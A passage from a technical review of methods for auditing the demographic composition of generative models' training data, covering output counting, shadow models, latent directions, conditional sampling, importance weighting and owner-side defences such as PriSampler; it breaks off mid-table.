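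Running the same classifier on the generated images and the training photographs separates the classifier's error from the GAN's. Zhou and colleagues applied a ready-made gender classifier, trained on celebrity photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia, to the AFAD models. When 30% of the training images showed men, the classifier labelled 59% of the generated images and 56% of the training images as men. The GANs accounted for about three of the 29 percentage points of error, and the classifier for the other 26. The GANs' true bias shift may have been somewhat larger, because a weak classifier compresses differences. Another ready-made classifier, trained on a different collection, worked well on both CelebA and AFAD, so an auditor does not need data from the generator's own source to build a usable labeller.

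Adding images reduced the error less once the sample reached a few hundred. For AFAD models trained on equal numbers of men and women, the average error fell from 17.8 percentage points with four images to 3.7 with 1,024. Chance alone would produce average errors of 18.8 points with four images and 1.2 with 1,024, so it explains nearly all of the error in the small sample but little of it in the large one.

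### Choosing the codes with shadow models

An auditor who can choose the latent codes might get the same accuracy from fewer images. Zhou and colleagues point out that a service may charge for each image or treat many requests as suspicious. Their method searches for a small set of codes that, when fed to a generator, should produce images with the attribute in the same proportion as in the generator's training data.

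The auditor first builds shadow models, which are GANs trained on data of known composition. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 of them for each task, 20 at each of the five training shares, with the same architecture and settings as the target models. The auditor then starts from n random codes and adjusts them to minimise

Σₖ L( share with the attribute among Gₖ(z₁), …, Gₖ(zₙ) ; Pₖ )

Here Gₖ is the k-th shadow model, Pₖ is its known training share, z₁ to zₙ are the codes, and the loss L grows with the gap between Pₖ and the share measured in Gₖ's images. All the shadow models receive the same codes. A perfect set of 100 codes would produce 30 male faces from every shadow model trained on 30% men and 70 from every one trained on 70% men. The codes are adjusted by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps that reduce the loss. This requires the classifier's confidence scores, because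 a count of yes/no labels does not change smoothly. The auditor then feeds the adjusted codes to the target model, labels the images, and calculates the share.

With 100 chosen codes, the average error was 9.8 points for gender in CelebA, 10.1 for age and 4.5 for income. It was 7.2 points for gender in AFAD and 4.9 for the digits. With 25 codes, the error was higher on every task, ranging from 7.7 to 14.9 points. But increasing the number of codes to 200 raised the average error for gender in CelebA to 12.6 points, slightly worse than always answering "50%".

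Zhou and colleagues also tested target models whose training data had a proportion of men outside the range used for the shadow models. They trained 21 target GANs on data with 20% men and used codes optimised on shadow models trained with 30% to 70% men. Eight of the 21 estimates were within two percentage points of the true proportion, and the researchers concluded that the method still works outside the shadow models' range.

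### Whether the chosen codes beat chance

For comparison, an estimate from 100 random images has an average absolute error of about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/100) if the labels are perfect and the generator reproduces its training share p. This error averages 3.8 percentage points across the five training shares, and all five errors for chosen codes are larger than that average.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because labelling errors and bias shifts also affect real random samples. The errors that remained with 20,000 random images give a rough idea of their size. The last column below combines these remaining errors with the chance error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

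| Task | Always answering 50% | 20,000 random codes | 100 chosen codes | 100 random codes, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, CelebA | 12.0 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 4.5 |
| Age, AFAD | 12.0 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| Income, census | 12.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

*Average error in percentage points.*

By this estimate, training 100 shadow models barely improved accuracy for age and income, and it doubled the error for gender in CelebA. The result outside the range looks similar. A sample of 100 random images with perfect labels would fall within two percentage points of a 20% share about 38% of the time, which matches the observed rate of eight out of 21.

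Zhou and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from a direct comparison. For each target model, they compared one estimate from chosen codes with 80 estimates from the same number of random codes, and counted how often the chosen codes came closer to the true proportion. Below about 150 images, the chosen codes came closer in most comparisons on three of the four tasks; the exception was gender in CelebA. Above that number, random codes came closer increasingly often. Chosen codes may therefore have a small advantage on some tasks. But they could come closer more often and still have a similar average error, and generating a few hundred more images usually takes an auditor far less computation than training 100 GANs.

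Theory also suggests that choosing codes will help little, because a latent code has no fixed meaning across separately trained generators. Rotation leaves a Gaussian prior unchanged, so rotating all the codes before they enter a generator changes which code produces which face but not the proportions in the output. Different first-layer weights can have the same effect as the rotation, and the training objective does not favor either set of weights. A code that produces a man in most of the shadow models may therefore produce a woman in the target.

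If the optimisation on the shadow models doesn't transfer to the target, the chosen codes should behave like any other 100 codes, which fits the results for age and income. The worsening on CelebA could come from overfitting. Each code for those models consists of 100 numbers, so the optimiser had 10,000 numbers to adjust with 100 codes and 20,000 with 200, but only 100 shadow models to fit. The objective also doesn't keep the codes close to the prior, so it can push them towards inputs that the target never received in training. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that the shadow datasets differed too much from the target datasets.

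Optimising latent codes on many shadow models might favour sets that cover the latent space evenly, and that benefit could still carry over to other generators. If neighbouring codes produce similar faces, an evenly spread set will give a steadier count than a random one. For example, suppose that codes for men lie on one side of a plane through the centre of the space and codes for women on the other. Every pair of opposite codes, z and −z, then produces one man and one woman, so the measured share is exactly 50% with no chance error. However, the auditor could construct an evenly spread set without any shadow models.

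An auditor could test this explanation by randomly rotating the whole set of optimised codes before using it. Rotation preserves the spacing of the codes but breaks any link between particular codes and particular faces. If the error stayed the same, the shadow models would have contributed nothing beyond good spacing.

The robustness tests by Zhou and colleagues are consistent with this doubt. They optimised codes on shadow models with a different architecture, trained on different photographs, and the estimates for CelebA were still close to the true shares. They take this as evidence that the method needs little knowledge of the target, but the estimates would also be close if the codes were acting as random draws, which work on any generator. Increasing the number of shadow models from 50 to 100 also made little difference, with the error on the age task going from 10.2 to 10.8 points.

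### Diffusion models

Counting random outputs also works on diffusion models. Hu and Pang (2023), in *PriSampler*, trained 20 of them on CelebA faces, using four model types and training sets that were 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% men. Two types were trained on 1,000 photographs and two on 50,000. The average error ranged from 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points across types, and the largest single error was 6.8 points. The estimates stabilized after about 500 images. Across ten snapshots of one model taken during training, the estimates generally improved as its image quality improved.

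The choice of sampler, the procedure that turns noise into an image, also affected the estimates. For one model whose training set was 20% men, the measured share was 19.2% with one sampler and 14.9% with another. The second estimate is only about five points too low, but that is about a quarter of the actual share.

Hu and Pang's experiments on tables of personal records show the generator's own error more clearly. A generated record states its gender or race in a column, so nobody has to classify it. For 12 properties of census, banking and medical data, the errors ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points. The breakdown by race in the census data is less reassuring:

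| Group in the census data | Training share | Share of generated records |
|---|---|---|
| White | 85.34% | 88.15% |
| Black | 9.64% | 8.88% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.21% | 1.90% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 0.98% | 0.62% |
| Other | 0.83% | 0.45% |

The model produced the three smallest groups 37% to 46% less often than they occurred in the data. This bias amplification barely affects an average error measured in percentage points. An auditor who took the generated share in the last row as the training share would estimate the group at roughly half its real size.

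Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models*, treat the two steps of the inference separately. For the step from the sample to the output share, they use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray:

P( |measured share − output share| ≥ ε + e ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of images, e is the classifier's error rate, and ε is the allowance for chance. With a 90% accurate classifier and 150 images, the estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within 20 percentage points of the output share. The guarantee is conservative because it holds for every possible share and allows for the classifier's full error rate. An auditor who knows the classifier's accuracies can do much better with the correction formula.

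No such guarantee exists for the step from the output share to the training share. Luo and colleagues note that the error in this step depends on the model's structure and training settings, and that nobody can calculate it in advance. In their experiments it tended to stay below five percentage points. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has to rely on that figure, although it comes from models that other people trained. Many of the groups an audit might examine also make up less than five percent of the training set.

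Their results also suggest a replacement for the weak age classifier. On the same two age groups in AFAD, CLIP was right 91% of the time without extra training, compared with 80% for a classifier they had trained on AFAD. If each labeller were equally accurate on both groups, using CLIP would cut the average labelling error across Zhou and colleagues' five training shares from 4.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

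Later research has mostly moved to other kinds of data. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety in diffusion models, discusses only Hu and Pang's study under property inference. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that generate networks, such as social networks. The researchers calculated properties directly from the generated networks, and their best estimate of the average number of connections per node was off by only 0.005.

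### Tests on language models

Tests on larger generators have used language models. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) three open models, each with about seven to eight billion parameters, on conversations between patients and doctors. The patients were female in 30%, 50% or 70% of the conversations. The researchers then prompted each model to write a patient's message, had GPT-4o label the gender in 2,000 outputs for each of three prompts, and counted the labels.

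Counting worked well for models that had learned to continue the whole conversation, including the patient's part, with average errors of 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points for Llama-3. Other models had learned only to write the doctor's answer to a given message, but the patient's gender appears mostly in the message. When 30% of the patients in the fine-tuning data were women, the count for one of these models, based on Llama-1, was about 66%, which was 36.5 points too high. The same model had produced 64% before fine-tuning, so the count reflected its earlier training more than the fine-tuning data.

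Like this second group, text-to-image models learn only what to output for a given input, in their case a caption. A fine-tuned image generator may also carry over proportions from its earlier training. If it does, a count of its outputs reflects both datasets.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned 35 to 42 shadow models on data with known proportions of women. They recorded how often words such as "ovaries" appeared in the outputs and trained a predictor to estimate the training proportion from these frequencies. For the Llama-1 models that had learned only the doctor's answers, the average error was 8.5 points, compared with about 18 for counting and 13 for always answering "50%". The predictor learns how the outputs change with the training proportion, so the proportion of women in the outputs does not need to match the one in the training data. Word frequencies also have the same meaning in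 every model, unlike latent codes.

This approach can be less accurate when the shadow models and the target have different base models. With shadow models built on Llama-3 and a target built on Llama-1, the errors for these models rose from about 7 to 20 points at training shares of 30% and 70%, which is no better than always answering "50%". For the models trained on whole conversations, the choice of base model made little difference.

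### How an owner can hide the training share

All the counting methods assume that the owner doesn't alter the proportions the generator naturally produces. *QuanText* (2026), a paper on protecting confidential facts about shared text, identifies the same assumption behind attacks on GANs and diffusion models, which require the generated distribution to reflect the private one. An owner can make the two distributions differ without changing the training data.

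The crudest way to hide the training-set proportion is to discard generated images. If 10% of the faces a model generates are men, the owner can discard images of women equal to 80% of the total and release the rest, which are half men and half women. Hu and Pang consider this too wasteful, particularly with slow diffusion models or when balancing several attributes at once, and propose PriSampler instead.

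PriSampler changes the images while the model is still removing noise from them. The owner first generates a batch of images, saves a half-finished version of each, and scores the finished images with an attribute classifier. A linear classifier then learns to separate the half-finished versions that became men from those that became women. Its boundary supplies a direction h, a latent direction for gender. For each new image, the sampler pauses at the same stage and replaces the half-finished image x with

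x′ = x + αh

A positive α produces an image of a man, and a negative α produces an image of a woman. By choosing the sign for each image, the owner can set the proportion of men and women in the output to any value without retraining the diffusion model.

Hu and Pang chose a target of 50% men. Across the CelebA models, whose training shares ranged from 10% to 50% men, the share measured with the PriSampler defence differed from 50% by less than one percentage point on average. For the race column of the census data, the defence moved all five groups to 20%, including one that made up 0.83% of the training data. An auditor who counted the outputs would conclude that the training data were balanced.

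The defence lowers image quality. Hu and Pang measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they match better in realism and variety. For a model trained on 30% men, the FID rose from 25.6 to 40.0. An outsider who doesn't know how good the undefended model was cannot easily use lower quality as a sign of tampering. Controlling two attributes was also harder than controlling one. When Hu and Pang tried to balance gender and age together, the share of men came to 51%, but the share of young faces fell only from 79% to 57%.

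Differential privacy, the standard protection for individuals in a dataset, is a poor alternative for this purpose. It adds noise during training to limit each example's influence on the model. Hu and Pang tested it on 50,000 photographs, 30% of them of men. With strong noise, the measured share of men was 44%, but the images showed only vague outlines of faces. With weaker noise, the share was 24% and the faces were still distorted.

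PriSampler works only while the owner controls the sampling, because an auditor with the model's weights can run an ordinary sampler and count as before. A newer defence for language models prevents this by changing the weights. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) continue training a finished model with rewards for whichever kind of output is too rare, until its share of the output reaches the owner's chosen value. On the medical conversations, with a target of 50% women, the average error of a count rose from 3.5 points to between 14 and 17, depending on the training method. The quality of the model's answers did not fall.

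The reasons for wanting such defences partly conflict with the purpose of an audit. Hu and Pang mention commercial secrecy, but also warn that leaked demographic proportions could expose a company to accusations of discrimination. The developers of the language-model defence acknowledge that owners could use it to hide demographic bias in training data, but judge that the confidentiality benefits outweigh this risk. The privacy argument is weaker than the commercial one because a proportion does not identify anyone. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) notes an exception for data that all come from one or a few people, such as health readings on someone's phone.

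Changing one proportion may leave traces of the original. On the defended language models trained on whole conversations, the predictor based on word frequencies had an average error of 7 to 8 percentage points. This was about twice its error on undefended models, but well below the 13 points from always answering "50%". The defence had balanced the patients' genders, but some words in the outputs, such as "her", still varied with the proportion of women in the training data.

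## Using latent directions and conditional sampling to find linked, rare and missing attributes

Counting attributes in random images is slow when the attributes are rare, and it cannot reveal an attribute that nobody thought to count. If 0.1% of a generator's faces have some attribute, 10,000 random images contain only about ten such faces, too few to show which other attributes tend to accompany it. An auditor who controls the latent codes can steer the generator towards these faces. Steering can reveal which attributes appear together and which combinations the generator fails to make. However, steered images don't show how common an attribute is unless the auditor corrects for the steering.

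### Finding a latent direction

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, found latent directions by labelling generated images. They generated 500,000 faces from random codes and scored each one with an attribute classifier trained on CelebA. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, then trained a linear classifier on 70% of them to separate the two groups using only their latent codes. This classifier's boundary in latent space is flat, and the vector n perpendicular to it is the latent direction. To strengthen or weaken the attribute, they added a positive or negative multiple of n to a face's code z, much as PriSampler does with half-finished images. For PGGAN, an early GAN for high-resolution faces, the boundaries correctly sorted more than 95% of the held-out extreme faces and more than 75% of the other 480,000.

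*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds directions without labels. For StyleGAN, it converts a million random codes into the second vector, w, and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which w varies most. A person then looks at how each direction changes an image and names the direction. The method is therefore useful for finding attributes that are not on the auditor's list.

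### From a boundary to a share

In an idealised case, the position of the boundary gives the output share. Suppose that the codes come from a standard Gaussian prior, that n has length 1, and that an image has the attribute exactly when n·z is greater than b. The number n·z then follows a standard bell curve whichever way n points, so

output share = 1 − Φ(b)

where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below b. The share is 50% if the boundary passes through the centre of the latent space (b = 0), about 16% at b = 1, 5% at b = 1.645 and 0.13% at b = 3. An auditor could even estimate the share of a very rare attribute without waiting for it to turn up, by moving random codes along n and recording the value of n·z at which the attribute appears.

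The boundaries found by Shen and colleagues cannot be used for this. The researchers assumed that every boundary passes through the centre, which would give every attribute a share of 50%. Yet they generated so many images partly because few would show eyeglasses. When they allowed the boundary to move, it hardly did, because of how they chose their training examples. In the idealised case, the top 10,000 of 500,000 faces have n·z above 2.05 and the bottom 10,000 have it below −2.05, so the boundary halfway between them is at 0 whatever the true value of b.

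Fitting the boundary to a random sample of labelled codes would avoid this problem, but real latent spaces also differ from the idealised one. The true boundary may be curved, or the attribute may occupy several separate regions. In StyleGAN, directions work better for w than for the original code, but w is not Gaussian. Härkönen and colleagues found that the principal coordinates of w in StyleGAN2 look nearly Gaussian, but a logarithmic plot, which magnifies the tails, shows asymmetries. Rare attributes lie in those tails, where small errors in b have large effects. Moving the boundary from 2.5 to 2.6 cuts the share by a quarter, from 0.62% to 0.47%.

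### Directions that change two attributes

When Shen and colleagues moved 2,000 PGGAN codes along the age direction, the average classifier score for age rose by 0.50, but the score for looking male also rose by 0.35. In the idealised case, the correlation between two attribute scores is n₁·n₂, the cosine of the angle between their directions. If two attributes each appear in half of all images and the cosine is 0.5, a third of all images have both, compared with a quarter if the attributes were independent.

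For PGGAN, the angles between attribute directions matched the correlations between attributes in both the generated images and the training photographs. Gender, age and eyeglasses were strongly linked, while pose and smiling were almost independent of the rest. For StyleGAN's vector w, nearly all the directions were at right angles, even though the same attributes were correlated in FFHQ. The cosine of the angle between two directions equals the correlation between their attributes only if the codes vary equally and independently in every direction. The components of w vary by very different amounts, so attributes can be correlated even when their directions are at right angles. An auditor should therefore measure correlations in randomly generated images.

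The attribute classifier can also create a link between attributes. In CelebA-HQ, the men tend to be older than the women, so a classifier trained on such data may rely on masculine features to predict age. An age direction found with that classifier would also change gender, even if the generator did not link the two. To avoid this, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used human labels in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, with five annotators rating each attribute in each of 5,000 random StyleGAN2 faces.

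Their direction for shorter hair still made faces look more masculine. This is better evidence of a link in the generator, and FFHQ, on which it was trained, has a similar imbalance in hair length. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed the unwanted change by making the hair direction perpendicular to the boundary normals of the other attributes. With just two attributes, the corrected direction is

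n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

The skin-colour direction hardly needed correcting. The researchers wanted matched faces for testing gender classifiers, so they did not estimate what the generator's training data contained. Their experience still shows that an auditor should check steered images. Annotators sometimes saw a man where the researchers had steered towards a woman, and 2,287 of the 8,000 steered images were discarded because they looked fake or ambiguous.

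A mixed direction can also help to identify an attribute that nobody has labelled. In *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) studied datasets in which a labelled attribute, such as smiling, is correlated with a hidden one, such as gender. They proved that, in a simplified latent space, a linear classifier for smiling also gives weight to the hidden attribute, by an amount that depends on the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). They therefore train two classifiers with different penalties and subtract a multiple of one from a multiple of the other so that smiling cancels out. Edits along the remaining direction then show the hidden attribute. The method needs the labelled dataset to train the generator, so it suits the dataset's owner better than an outsider.

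### Combinations that are hard to make

Härkönen and colleagues found edits that worked on some faces but not others. Their makeup and lipstick directions had little or no effect on male-presenting faces, and a direction that added wrinkles to adults left children almost unchanged. Using a gender direction and an age direction together produced every combination except a masculine child. Some directions also changed the background. Making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, while making it more of a family car tended to put it in woods or city streets. The researchers suggest that these backgrounds come from car marketing photographs, but checking this hypothesis would require counting images in the training data.

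The failed makeup edit has several possible explanations. FFHQ may contain few men with makeup, or the generator may have failed to learn from those examples. The generator may also be able to produce such faces, but not by following a direction based mostly on women with makeup. Conditional sampling helps to test this last explanation because it searches for any latent codes that produce a man with makeup.

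Nie, Vahdat and Anandkumar (2021), in *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models*, developed a method of this kind called LACE. It gives each latent code z an energy, which is lower for more probable codes:

energy = −log p(c | G(z)) + ½‖z‖²

Here G(z) is the image, and p(c | G(z)) is the classifier's probability that it has the requested attribute c. The second term comes from the Gaussian prior and penalises codes far from the centre. The sampler starts from a random code and repeatedly adjusts it to make the attribute more probable. To request several attributes, the user adds their classifier terms. Preparing a classifier for StyleGAN2 took two minutes with 10,000 labelled codes. According to another classifier, 99.8% of the resulting images matched the requested setting for eyeglasses. Nie and colleagues suggest using LACE to find unknown biases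 in existing generators.

They also requested combinations that they say were absent from the training set, such as a 15-year-old with a beard and eyeglasses who is not smiling. "Training set" may mean the 10,000 labelled codes rather than all of FFHQ. The classifier's labels matched the request on smiling for 94% of these images and on eyeglasses for 98%. Shen and colleagues likewise found that PGGAN could produce many faces with eyeglasses and many in profile, although its training data contained few of either. An auditor who can generate a combination therefore has not shown that it appears in the training data.

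When a generator fails to produce an attribute, the attribute may be rare in the training data, but the steering method may also be at fault. Wu, Motamed and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Visual Prompt*, steered a StyleGAN2 model towards "a person yawning" and "a baby with long hair" and got distorted or odd-looking images. They note that pictures of either subject are uncommon in FFHQ, but they steered with CLIP, which may represent those phrases poorly.

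### Why steering removes the share

Bayes' rule gives the distribution of codes that conditional sampling aims for:

p(z | c) = p(z) × p(c | G(z)) / P(c)

P(c) is the average of the classifier's probability for c over all codes from the prior. If the classifier is accurate, P(c) equals the share of outputs with the attribute, which is what the auditor wants to measure. Dividing by P(c) makes the probabilities of the steered codes add up to 1, whether the attribute was common or rare. The sampler doesn't need to calculate P(c), because it uses only the gradient of log p(z | c) with respect to z, and P(c) is the same for every z.

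Conditional sampling can show what accompanies an attribute, but not how common the attribute is. If 40% of one generator's faces and 4% of another's look like women, and the women from the two generators look alike, conditional sampling for women gives similar images from both. If 70% of a generator's faces with eyeglasses look male, an accurate conditional sampler preserves that 70%. An estimate from 400 steered images has a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. If only 1% of random faces had eyeglasses, collecting 400 of them without steering would take about 40,000 images.

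Two conditional samples can also reveal the ratio between two shares, because

P(c) / P(d) = P(c | d) / P(d | c)

If 20% of the faces steered towards beards have eyeglasses and 40% of those steered towards eyeglasses have beards, eyeglasses are half as common as beards. Counting beards in random images would then give the share of images with each attribute.

These calculations require a sampler that follows the target distribution closely. Nie and colleagues tried three samplers with the same energy function on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the generated images matched the requested class 75%, 94% and 97% of the time. The three samplers cannot all have followed the same distribution, so an apparent link between attributes may depend on the choice of sampler.

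### Recovering the share with importance weights

An auditor can undo the effect of steering if they know the density q(z) from which the steered codes came. They give each image the weight p(z)/q(z), which compares how likely its code is under the prior and under the steering distribution. The output share is then

P(c) = average of [p(z)/q(z)] × [1 if the image has the attribute, otherwise 0]

over the steered images.

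In the idealised case with b = 3, the auditor could move the centre of the prior three units along n. Half of the steered images would then have the attribute, and each image would have a weight of exp(4.5 − 3n·z). With 1,000 steered images, the estimate would be 0.135% with a margin of about 0.015 percentage points. Random sampling would need more than 200,000 images for the same precision. However, the weights do not correct labelling errors, and the rate of those errors can easily exceed a share this small.

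LACE's energy gives the density of the steered codes only up to the unknown factor P(c), so it cannot supply the weights by itself. Wu and colleagues developed a method called PromptGen that does provide a usable density. It trains an invertible neural network f to turn Gaussian noise ε into steered codes z = f(ε), and

log q(z) = log p(ε) − log |det(∂f/∂ε)|

where p(ε) is the Gaussian density and the last term measures how much f stretches or compresses the space around ε. When a classifier does the steering, the target density again contains the output share as a constant, which Wu and colleagues call Z. Their training objective omits Z because it does not affect which network is best. An auditor could estimate it by averaging p(z) × p(c | G(z)) / q(z) over the codes that the network produces.

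This estimate can be wrong without an obvious sign. If the network never reaches half of the faces with eyeglasses, the weighted average omits them, and the estimated share is half the true one. Drawing some codes from the ordinary prior reduces this risk. Small errors in many dimensions can also make the weights useless. If a steering network leaves each of 512 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, the weights vary so much that two million steered images carry about as much information as one random image. Shifting the codes along a single direction, as in the example above, avoids this problem.

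Steered sampling can make a skewed generator look more balanced if the images are not weighted. Maragkoudakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling Strategies for Mitigating Bias in Face Synthesis Methods*, generated 5,000 faces with a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ. The largest of four age groups was 21.3 times the size of the smallest. They then added images from latent codes close to those of faces in under-represented groups, which lowered the ratio to 16.7. Adding images from codes on lines between pairs of selected faces lowered it to 11.4. The generator did not change, so an auditor who received only the final images would underestimate its age imbalance.

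### Bias from the steering model

A link between attributes in steered images may come from the model used to steer them. Wu and colleagues used CLIP to steer a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ towards "a photo of a person without makeup", and 81.6% of the resulting faces looked like women's. Men are less likely to wear makeup, so we would expect most photographs of faces without it to show men. If half of the women and none of the men in a balanced set wore makeup, only a third of the faces without it would be women's.

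Wu and colleagues attribute the result to what they call a reporting bias in CLIP's training captions: people are more likely to write "without makeup" about a woman. To test whether CLIP was responsible, they used it to search LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, for pictures that matched the same text. All the images they show from this search are of women. The search did not involve StyleGAN2, so this is good evidence that CLIP can link the absence of makeup to women by itself. It is weaker evidence for the caption explanation, because the search compared the text with the images and ignored their original captions. CLIP can also misread negation. Steering towards "a man without beard" produced mostly men with beards, although Wu and colleagues judged that CLIP did understand the absence of makeup.

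To separate the generator's bias from CLIP's, an auditor can start with random images and have people label gender and makeup separately. If a third of the faces without makeup are women in this sample but 82% are in the steered one, the steering accounts for the difference. For an attribute too rare to study in random images, the auditor can repeat the steering with a classifier trained on different data and see whether the link remains. The auditor can also run the steering model, without the generator, on a set of photographs whose composition is known and see which ones it scores highest. Combining importance weights with human labels would also work if the steering reaches all the relevant faces. The steering model would then affect the precision of the estimate but not its expected value.

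### Comparing two generators

An auditor who does not know which attributes to look for may be able to use another generator as a reference. Olson, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-GAN Auditing*, search two generators for latent directions at the same time. They sort the directions into those both generators share, those found only in the audited generator, and those missing from it.

Latent codes from separately trained generators have no common meaning, so the method compares the images they produce. A pretrained image-recognition network converts each image into a list of features, and the method records how these features change when a code moves along a direction. Two directions count as shared if they change the features in similar ways. To find a missing attribute, the method searches for a direction in the reference generator that leads to images the audited generator is unlikely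 to produce. A small network trained on samples from both generators estimates how likely an image is under one compared with the other.

Olson and colleagues tested the method on seven GANs, each trained on CelebA after they had removed all photographs with one or more chosen attributes, such as hats, eyeglasses or beards. The reference was a GAN trained on the full CelebA. For each removed attribute, they ranked all the attributes by how much they changed along each "missing" direction and took the removed attribute's best rank, r. The score was 1/r, so a best rank of first scored 1 and second scored 0.5. The average was 0.41, compared with 0.30 for the best of five alternatives. They report that the method recovered the missing attribute in every case, and their example images support this, but the average score means that another attribute often changed more than the removed one.

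The experiment also tested only attributes that were completely absent from the training data, not those that had become rarer, such as a group whose share had fallen from 10% to 5%. The method always returned four "missing" directions in these tests, a number fixed in advance, so the auditor has to judge whether any of them represents a real gap. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not find every important attribute.

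Two generators can also share a direction without sharing the corresponding training content. The method found a direction that made faces look like sketches both in a GAN trained on museum portraits and in one trained on CelebA, which contains only photographs. Differences between generators can come from their design as well as their data, and the researchers use the method to compare two versions of StyleGAN3 trained on the same data. An audit of training data should therefore use a reference generator with known training data and the same architecture and training settings as the audited one.

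### Directions in diffusion models

Recent research on diffusion models looks for directions inside the denoising network. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) studied the activations of the network's middle layer in two versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers entered a prompt, used an add-on that lets the model predict the finished image in a single step, and recorded the activations as a vector. The difference between the vectors for "a portrait of a woman" and "a portrait of a man" works as a gender direction. Adding it while the model was generating a king, a farmer or a scientist changed the person's apparent gender.

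To find the default gender of a profession, they measured whether the vector for a neutral prompt such as "a doctor" was closer to the vector for "a female doctor" or "a male doctor". They compared these distances with the share of women, as labelled by CLIP, in images generated from the neutral prompts. The table shows some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Profession | Distance to female prompt minus distance to male prompt | Share of women in images |
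|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 2% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% |

The distances are a rough guide to which professions the model depicts as male, but they do not measure the share of men in its images. Doctors were closer to the male prompt than chefs were, yet the images of doctors showed almost four times as many women. The percentages are consistent with samples of 60 images per profession. Samples of that size would give margins of error of up to 13 percentage points, but this gap is too large to be due to chance.

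Zeng and colleagues also used the vectors to look for associations that nobody had specified. They entered 24,700 captions of food photographs and grouped the resulting vectors automatically. One group had little in common except square plates, and another consisted of food on rectangular plates. A group's size depends on which captions the researchers entered, so it does not show how often the model would produce square plates or how many were in its training data.

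Other recent work uses directions to correct models. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates a diffusion model's activations into features for individual attributes and identifies those that control biased content, so that developers can adjust them. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for hidden shortcuts without needing labels for them, but in image classifiers rather than image generators. Zeng and colleagues come closer to an audit, but they test whether their distances are related to an attribute's share of the generated images, not its share of the training images. To make these measures useful for auditing data, researchers would have to train diffusion models on datasets with different known proportions of an attribute and test whether the directions or distances change with the proportions.

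## Experiments that train models on data of known composition

Zhou and colleagues, and Hu and Pang, measured the bias shift as a by-product of property inference, and for gender they mostly found average errors of a few percentage points. Researchers who study the shift directly disagree about it. Maluleke and colleagues concluded that GANs preserve the racial composition of their training data, whereas *Debias Anything* (2026), a paper on correcting diffusion models, starts from the view that these models inherit imbalances "and often exaggerate them".

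The cleanest evidence comes from models that take no text prompt, because captions and prompt wording cannot cause the shift. Most experiments on these models also used no guidance.

### What a confidence interval can establish

Maluleke and colleagues drew three overlapping training sets of 12,000 photographs from FairFace, using only faces labelled Black or white. Black faces made up 80% of one set, 50% of another and 20% of the third. They trained a StyleGAN2-ADA model, a variant of StyleGAN2 for limited data, on each set and also examined a model trained on FFHQ. Paid annotators labelled the faces in 1,000 images from each generator, and in samples of the real photographs, as Black, white, neither, or impossible to tell. Three people answered each question. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed more than two of ten hidden test questions or answered repeated questions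 inconsistently.

The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval around each generator's measured share. The training share fell inside all four intervals, which they took to mean that the generators had preserved it. A strength of the design is that they annotated real and generated faces with the same procedure, so a labelling habit that affects both equally cannot create a difference between them.

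However, a training share inside the interval is only one of many values for the generator's share that the sample does not rule out. Black faces made up 4% of the FFHQ sample, or about 40 images in 1,000. The margin of error for such a share is 1.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 2.8% to 5.2%. If the generator's true share were 3%, it would produce Black faces a quarter less often than they appear in the training data, but an interval from 1,000 images would still include 4% about half the time.

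The FFHQ training share is itself an estimate from 1,000 photographs. If both samples show 4%, the true shares could still differ by up to 1.7 points in either direction, which is more than two-fifths of the 4% share. To measure a 4% share to within a tenth of its value, the researchers would have needed about 9,200 images.

The FairFace results are stronger because the margin of error for a 20% share is about 2.5 points, so a fall to 14% would almost certainly have been detected. They are good evidence against large shifts between two well-represented groups but provide little evidence about small groups. The published comparison also leaves out faces that annotators placed in neither category or could not judge, so it could miss an increase in ambiguous faces between the training data and the generator's output.

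Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, got a different result with a larger sample. They generated 10,000 faces with the official StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ and labelled them for seven attributes with ready-made classifiers. They measured imbalance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, which is zero for an even split. The generated faces were less balanced than FFHQ on all seven attributes.

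Because the divergence is hard to picture, the last two columns give the corresponding size of the smaller group for a yes/no attribute, assuming natural logarithms.

| Attribute | Divergence, FFHQ | Divergence, outputs | Smaller group, FFHQ | Smaller group, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
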